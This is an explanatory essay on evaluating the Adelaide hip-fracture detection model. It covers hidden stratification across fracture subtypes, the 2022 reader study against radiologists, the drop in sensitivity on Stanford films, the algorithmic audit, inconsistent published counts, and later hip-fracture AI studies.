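A model can detect fractures well overall but still be poor at detecting one kind. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this problem hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, a preprint that the same four authors expanded into a conference paper (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020). A single label such as "fracture" covers cases that look different and carry different risks, and a good average can hide poor results on a small group. The study's Adelaide test data had 643 fractures, 38 of them subtle. A model that missed all 38 and found every other fracture would still have a sensitivity of 94%.

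They tried a remedy called schema completion on the hip data. A schema is the set of labels in a dataset. An expert lists the clinically important subtypes, labels the test cases by subtype, and measures performance on each one. The training images don't need new labels and the model doesn't need retraining. For the hip data, Oakden-Rayner supplied location and character labels like those used for the generated sentences.

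The last column below converts the published sensitivities into approximate numbers of missed fractures.

| Subtype | Fractures | Sensitivity | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fractures | 643 | 98.1% | 12 |
| *Location* | | | |
| Subcapital | 169 | 98.7% | 2 |
| Cervical | 81 | 91.1% | 7 |
| Pertrochanteric | 319 | 99.7% | 1 |
| Subtrochanteric | 29 | 95.7% | 1 |
| *Displacement* | | | |
| Subtle | 38 | 90.0% | 4 |
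| Mild | 185 | 98.3% | 3 |
| Moderate | 192 | 100% | 0 |
| Severe | 228 | 99.6% | 1 |
| *Fragmentation* | | | |
| Comminuted | 169 | 100% | 0 |

The model missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures overall, and it missed cervical fractures nearly as often as subtle ones. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report both differences as significant (p < 0.01). Each fracture has both a location and a degree of displacement, so the four subtle misses and the seven cervical misses may include some of the same films.

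The four displacement grades cover all 643 fractures, so the model's misses across them should total 12, but the published figures give about eight. The paper doesn't explain the gap, which is too large to be rounding. The ranking would hold even if all four unexplained misses were mildly displaced fractures, because the model would then have missed only 4% of that group, against 10% of the subtle ones.

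The result for subtle fractures also rests on small numbers. If the 12 misses were spread at random among the 643 fractures, four or more would fall in the subtle group about 0.4% of the time. For three or more, the figure is about 3%, so one fewer miss in that group would have put the result above the reported threshold. With four misses in 38 subtle fractures, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 96%. The cervical result is stronger, because seven of the 12 misses would fall in that group by chance only about 0.02% of the time.

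### Why subtle fractures matter most

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues (2022) defined a subtle fracture as one with little or no step in the cortex, the hard outer layer of the bone. A severely displaced fracture is offset by more than half the width of the bone, and a doctor would probably see it without software. About two-thirds of the test fractures were moderately or severely displaced, and the model missed only one of those 420. These fractures raise the model's average performance, but they are also the ones where a second opinion helps least.

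According to the 2022 paper, patients get no diagnosis from their first x-ray mainly because some fractures look subtle. A fracture detector could spare some of these patients a delay, but only if it works on the films that doctors find difficult. A low score on such a film could do harm by reassuring a doctor who was already unsure.

Some of the misses may come from the choice of operating point. The conference paper notes that the subtypes differed significantly from the overall results in sensitivity at the chosen operating point, but not in AUC. Lowering the cut-off until the model flagged half of all unfractured hips would raise sensitivity to 100% for cervical fractures and 95% for subtle ones. A lower cut-off could therefore recover the missed cervical fractures, but with more false alarms. About two of the 38 subtle fractures would be missed even at that impractical setting, because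 they scored lower than a typical unfractured hip.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues attribute the weak results to faint visual signs in subtle fractures and to the rarity of cervical fractures. The first explanation fits the table well. The second is less convincing, because subtrochanteric fractures were even rarer and the model missed only about one of 29. Cervical fractures may be subtle more often, but the paper doesn't break the results down by location and subtlety together.

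An experiment in the conference paper gives better evidence about rarity. It used CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small everyday photographs. When the team removed three-quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy fell by 14 percentage points on dolphins but by only four on marine mammals as a whole. A model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest x-rays had an AUC of 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the usual treatment, and 0.77 for those without one.

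### How far the subtype test goes

Schema completion can only find weaknesses in subtypes that someone thought to label. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that labelling every possible subtype is impractical and that new treatments can make a list of subtypes out of date. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), a paper on finding hidden subgroups in medical images, notes that the information available to developers often doesn't correspond to the failures that matter clinically. Similarly, the Adelaide matching could only balance variables that the hospital had recorded.

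Oakden-Rayner and Dunnmon, in their blog post about the work, *Improving Medical AI Safety by Addressing Hidden Stratification*, suggest concentrating on subtypes that are likely to be hard for a model and dangerous to miss. If the test set has too few cases of such a subtype, developers should collect more of them rather than thousands more random cases. Subtle hip fractures fit this description, and 38 cases are too few for a firm estimate.

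The post also proposes that a fracture detector should have to equal humans on subtle fractures as well as obvious ones. By that standard, the subtype results qualify the "radiologist-level" claim but do not refute it. The matched test had supported the more basic claim that the model detects fractures. The model's 90% sensitivity on these films is low compared with its own average, but radiologists find them hard too, and neither version of the hidden stratification paper measured how many of the 38 radiologists would have caught.

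## The 2022 reader study, Stanford test and algorithmic audit

Five years after the first preprint, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested the Adelaide model and a group of radiologists on the same X-rays. They also tested the model on X-rays from a California hospital and searched its errors for patterns. They report in *The Lancet Digital Health* that the model "outperformed the radiologists tested", but this result depends heavily on how they counted the radiologists' uncertain answers.

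### The reader study

The team drew 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips at random from the Royal Adelaide's emergency films. Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read all 400 on the high-quality monitors that Australian standards require for a formal report. They knew only that each patient had come to an emergency department and needed a pelvic X-ray. Oakden-Rayner notes in her thesis that radiologists normally get more information, and that the experiment tested visual skill rather than diagnosis as a whole. Eight other doctors read the films on ordinary hospital monitors.

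Readers could call a hip definitely fractured or not fractured. They could also answer "likely fracture" or "likely not a fracture", both of which included a request for more imaging. The main analysis counted only definite answers of fracture as fracture diagnoses.

| | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Adelaide model | 0.994 | 0.988 to 0.999 |
| Five radiologists, diagnostic conditions | 0.969 | 0.960 to 0.978 |
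| The same five, counting "likely fracture" as a fracture | 0.985 | 0.958 to 1.000 |
| Three radiologists, ordinary monitors | 0.943 | |
| Five doctors from other specialties, ordinary monitors | 0.902 | |

The team set the model's operating point at 0.62, using the development data, not the test films, to match the best radiologist's sensitivity. At that setting the model found 191 of the 200 fractures and raised one false alarm. The highest sensitivity among the radiologists was 94.5%, or 189 fractures, and the highest specificity was 97.5%, or five false alarms.

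### How five yes-or-no readers get a curve

To compare the radiologists with the model, the team had to turn their five points on the ROC plot into an AUC. In *Docs are ROCs*, Oakden-Rayner and Lyle Palmer borrow one from meta-analysis, the practice of pooling results from many studies. They treat each reader as a separate study of the same test and fit a summary ROC curve through the points. The version in their worked examples assumes that

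$$\text{sensitivity} = f^{\,\theta}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{1}{1+\theta}$$

where $f$ is the false alarm rate and $\theta$ is a number between 0 and 1 that is smaller for more skilled readers. The software estimates a typical $\theta$ for the group and allows for real differences between readers.

Suppose two doctors are equally skilled, with $\theta = 0.1$, but one calls a fracture far more readily. The reluctant one has a false alarm rate of 1% and a sensitivity of 63%, while the other has 20% and 85%. Averaging these figures gives a false alarm rate of 10.5% and a sensitivity of 74%, but the curve that both doctors lie on has a sensitivity of 80% at that rate. A shortfall like this can change the outcome of a comparison. In a well-known study of skin cancer, the average point for 22 dermatologists fell inside the AI model's curve, which made the model look better. Oakden-Rayner and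 Palmer's summary curve gave the dermatologists an AUC of 0.97, against 0.94 for the model. The method therefore tends to help the humans, and the Adelaide team deserves some credit for applying it to their own model.

It has a weakness, because five points cover only part of the plot and the formula fills in the rest. The gap between 0.994 and 0.969 therefore depends partly on the assumed shape of the radiologists' curve. Halligan and colleagues had raised a similar objection to curves built from confidence ratings.

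### What counted as calling a fracture

A radiologist who answered "likely fracture, needs further imaging" about a broken hip got the same mark as one who called it normal. The 2017 comparison was somewhat more lenient and counted a report as correct if it described a subtle fracture and suggested CT to confirm it.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used the stricter rule because they wanted to estimate how often the model could spare a patient further imaging and so shorten the wait for admission and surgery. A radiologist who asks for a scan doesn't save that time, even if the suspicion is right. But the model saves it only if surgeons trust its output enough to skip the scan.

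The rule is much less suitable for comparing how well the radiologists and the model detect fractures. The model had no option to request a scan, so it always had to give an answer. When the team simulated a forced choice by counting "likely fracture" as a fracture and "likely not a fracture" as a negative, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. The interval around that figure contains the model's entire interval, so this comparison gives no good evidence that either was better. The authors report the result as a secondary finding and say that a forced choice doesn't reflect clinical practice. That is true, but the study already departed from clinical practice by having the radiologists read 400 films without any patient history.

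The study supports a narrower claim than the one in its abstract. Using one frontal film, the model gave firm, correct answers more often than these five radiologists, who were less willing to commit, but the model and the radiologists performed similarly on detection alone.

### The Stanford test

The team externally validated the model on X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center, in the first reported test of the model on another institution's films. Their collaborators there randomly selected 46 fractured and 100 unfractured hips. Removing hips with metal implants and images with patient details printed on them left 40 fractured and 41 unfractured hips.

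The AUC at Stanford was 0.980, not significantly different from the Adelaide result (p = 0.20), although with so few films the confidence interval was wide, from 0.931 to 1.000. But at the preset operating point of 0.62, sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The model missed 10 of the 40 fractures and produced no false positives. Even allowing for the small sample, the true sensitivity at Stanford was probably between 59% and 87%.

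The AUC can survive such a fall because it depends only on the order of the scores. The scores below are invented.

| | Fractured hips | Unfractured hips |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 | 0.30, 0.10, 0.05, 0.01 |
| Hospital B | 0.90, 0.70, 0.20, 0.02 | 0.01, 0.005, 0.002, 0.001 |

At both hospitals, every fractured hip scores higher than every unfractured one, so the AUC is a perfect 1. A cut-off of 0.62 detects all four fractures at A but only two of the four at B. Lowering it to 0.015 would detect all four at B without a false alarm, but would cause three false alarms at A.

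At Stanford the team had to lower the cut-off to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%. Sensitivity was then 97.4% and specificity 87.8%, or about five false alarms among the 41 unfractured hips. At this cut-off a score of 0.0002 counts as a fracture, so the scores can't be read as probabilities. The cut-off also depends on a single film. With 40 fractures, a sensitivity above 95% allows only one miss, so the cut-off has to be just below the second-lowest fracture score. Because the team chose it after seeing the results, it would probably do somewhat worse on new Stanford films.

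In the thesis version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner and her co-authors say of the shift, "we do not have a reasonable explanation". They add that, at face value, a model that keeps its AUC should also keep a fairly stable sensitivity and specificity. The invented scores show why it need not. The low scores that the model gave Stanford's fractures remain unexplained. The published paper omits this admission but still concludes that the fall in sensitivity would make the system "clinically unusable" at Stanford until someone had set a new operating point with local data. The abstract's statement that the model "maintained performance" is true only of how well it ranked cases.

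### The audit

An algorithmic audit is a structured search for the ways a model fails and the harm each failure could do. Oakden-Rayner helped develop the medical version, and her thesis includes the paper that describes it, *The medical algorithmic audit* by Liu, Glocker and colleagues. They adapted a framework for auditing AI inside companies, and ask what is the worst mistake a system can make, rather than how well it can perform.

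The audit begins with failure mode and effects analysis, a technique from engineering. The auditors write down the system's purpose, here to detect hip fractures so that patients could go straight to the orthopaedic team. They map each step from the X-ray to the treatment, list what could go wrong at each one, and score every possible failure. The hip audit scored severity from 1 (no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (possible injury or death), and frequency from 1 (less than once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The method also allows a score for how easily staff would notice the failure, but the auditors left it out because the existing workflow would have caught few of the risks. The combined score only ranks the risks by priority, and Liu, Glocker and colleagues warn against treating any particular value as safe.

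The auditors then test the model on subgroups. Some are standard, such as age and sex, and others come from clinical knowledge, such as fracture type. Finally, a radiologist reviews every error to look for anything the planned subgroup tests missed.

The model made ten errors on the 400 films, nine missed fractures and one false alarm. Several of the misread hips had abnormal bone, so the auditors rechecked all 400 films and found six with either Paget's disease, which disturbs the internal pattern of the bone, or a badly deformed femoral head. The model had misread three of the six, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall. Two were missed fractures and the third was the false alarm. The auditors suggested monitoring such cases and, if the problem proved real, excluding deformed hips from the model's intended use.

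In another error, the model missed a plainly displaced fracture, which a doctor would be expected to see at once. The team used saliency maps to audit the model, as the "false hope" paper had recommended. The maps often highlighted the inner edge of the femoral neck, which forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that radiologists check for breaks. They almost never strongly highlighted the outer edge, even where the fracture had clearly broken it. In the missed case, the outer edge was broken, but the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible curve on the inner side. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that this curve may have led the model to classify the hip as intact, though they say that little can be learned from one error.

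The study's subgroup results complicate this idea. The model's AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. If the missed fracture belonged to either group, it must have scored higher than nearly all the unfractured hips but below the 0.62 operating point. A lower operating point would then have caught it.

The team expects the objection that these groups are too small to be statistically reliable, and answers that an audit looks for possible sources of harm and isn't meant to measure how common they are. This is a good defence of the warning about abnormal bone. Three errors in six films are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 12% to 88%, and the team defined the group after seeing the errors, but a hospital can still use the finding to decide what to check. The defence doesn't support the paper's conclusion that the model's behaviour is "mostly consistent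 with that of human experts", because small groups can't show that a model is safe. The team had no data on race or ethnicity, so they couldn't test those subgroups.

### The subtypes again

The 2022 study adds the human figures that the earlier subtype study lacked, though for fewer fractures.

| Subtype | Sensitivity in the earlier study (fractures) | Model AUC, 2022 (fractures) | Radiologists' AUC, 2022 |
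|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 90.0% (38) | 0.964 (9) | 0.982 |
| Mild displacement | 98.3% (185) | 0.998 (61) | 0.969 |
| Moderate displacement | 100% (192) | 1.000 (56) | 0.990 |
| Severe displacement | 99.6% (228) | 1.000 (74) | 0.946 |
| Subcapital | 98.7% (169) | 0.999 (66) | 0.980 |
| Cervical | 91.1% (81) | 0.984 (23) | 0.982 |
| Pertrochanteric | 99.7% (319) | 0.999 (105) | 0.958 |
| Subtrochanteric | 95.7% (29) | 0.970 (6) | 0.968 |

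The model scored lowest on subtle, cervical and subtrochanteric fractures in both studies. The two sets of films come from the same hospital and probably overlap, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Subtle fractures are also the only subgroup, including those by age and sex, in which the radiologists had a higher AUC than the model, but there were only nine. If the team compared them with all 200 unfractured hips, one subtle fracture scoring below about a third of those hips would be enough to lower the model's AUC to 0.964.

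The radiologists' column also needs caution, because it implies that they were worse at severe fractures than at subtle ones, which is hard to believe when the bones are offset by more than half their width. The fitted curves probably become unreliable when the data are split this finely. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues see "no obviously aberrant model behaviour" in these results, but a safer conclusion is that nine films are too few to show whether the model helps with the fractures that doctors find hardest.

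### An unexplained count

The publications give different fracture counts for the Royal Adelaide test set. The 2017 preprint and the 2018 sentence study used 348, and the 2019 subtype study used 643. The text of the 2022 paper gives 640 among 4,577 hips, but its table of dataset characteristics gives 356 for the same dataset. Both 2022 figures match a stated prevalence of 14%, because 640 is 14% of the hips and 356 is 14% of the 2,490 films.

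The thesis also reports a sensitivity of 94.5% on the full test set, with a 95% interval from 91.7% to 96.6%. The width of that interval suggests there were fewer than 640 fractures. The standard exact method gives a narrower interval for 640 fractures, from about 92.5% to 96.2%, and a much closer match for 348, from 91.6% to 96.7%. However, according to the 2022 paper, surgery confirmed 585 of the fractures, which is impossible if there were only 356.

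The paper's main text doesn't reconcile these numbers. The discrepancy largely doesn't affect the reader study, which used a fixed 200 fractures. It matters more for the results on the full test set and for anyone trying to trace the data. The 2022 test set has over 1,200 more hips than the 2017 test set, although the paper describes the model as previously developed. The paper states that no patient was in both the development and test data, but the published counts aren't enough to check this.

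### Hip fracture AI since then

More recent studies have tested whether doctors read hip films better with AI than without it, which the Adelaide team did not test. The largest result concerns OccuNet, a model for detecting femoral neck fractures that Nai-Feng Tian and colleagues in Wenzhou, China, described in the journal *Radiology* in September 2026. According to *AI model on par with experts in finding femoral-neck fractures*, a report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, they tested it on 1,766 patients, 1,006 of them in external test sets. Every patient had also had a CT or MRI scan. With OccuNet, radiologists' sensitivity rose from 93.7% to 97.2% and emergency physicians' from 84.3% to 95.6%, and both groups read faster.

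The study also included 189 fractures that had been invisible or unclear on the first X-ray. OccuNet alone found 94.7% of these, radiologists 86.2% and emergency physicians 68.8%. These cases are far better evidence on difficult fractures than Adelaide's nine subtle ones. With an 86% detection rate, the radiologists were probably looking harder than they would on a busy shift, as readers in an experiment tend to, so the benefit in a real emergency department could be larger or smaller.

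*Hip fracture detection on radiographs using an artificial intelligence-based support tool* (2026) reports that eight junior doctors missed 49% fewer fractures with AI support. Alone, the tool had 99% sensitivity but only 73% specificity. If 14% of films showed a fracture, more than 60% of its alarms would be false. Yet the doctors' specificity barely changed, from 90% to 91%, so they must have dismissed most of the false alarms. This is encouraging given the experiments in which explanations led doctors to follow wrong advice. It also shows that a tool can be useful at an operating point that would be unacceptable if it worked alone.

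Other recent work is also favourable. *Artificial Intelligence-Guided Assessment of Femoral Neck Fractures in Radiographs* (Ramadanov, Lettner and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis, concludes that using AI as an aid in routine radiology "seems justified". *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* (Salzmann, Diallo and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI reduces the need for CT scans in emergency rooms, a benefit the Adelaide team had hoped for.

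These results are for other models, so they are weak evidence of how the Adelaide model would perform in use. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues wrote in 2022 that they next planned to run a randomised controlled trial of it in a clinical environment. Such a trial could measure the benefits listed in their audit, including a shorter wait for surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Tian and colleagues also want OccuNet tested prospectively, on new patients as they arrive. Evidence on patient outcomes and costs is needed too, according to the editorial published with their paper.
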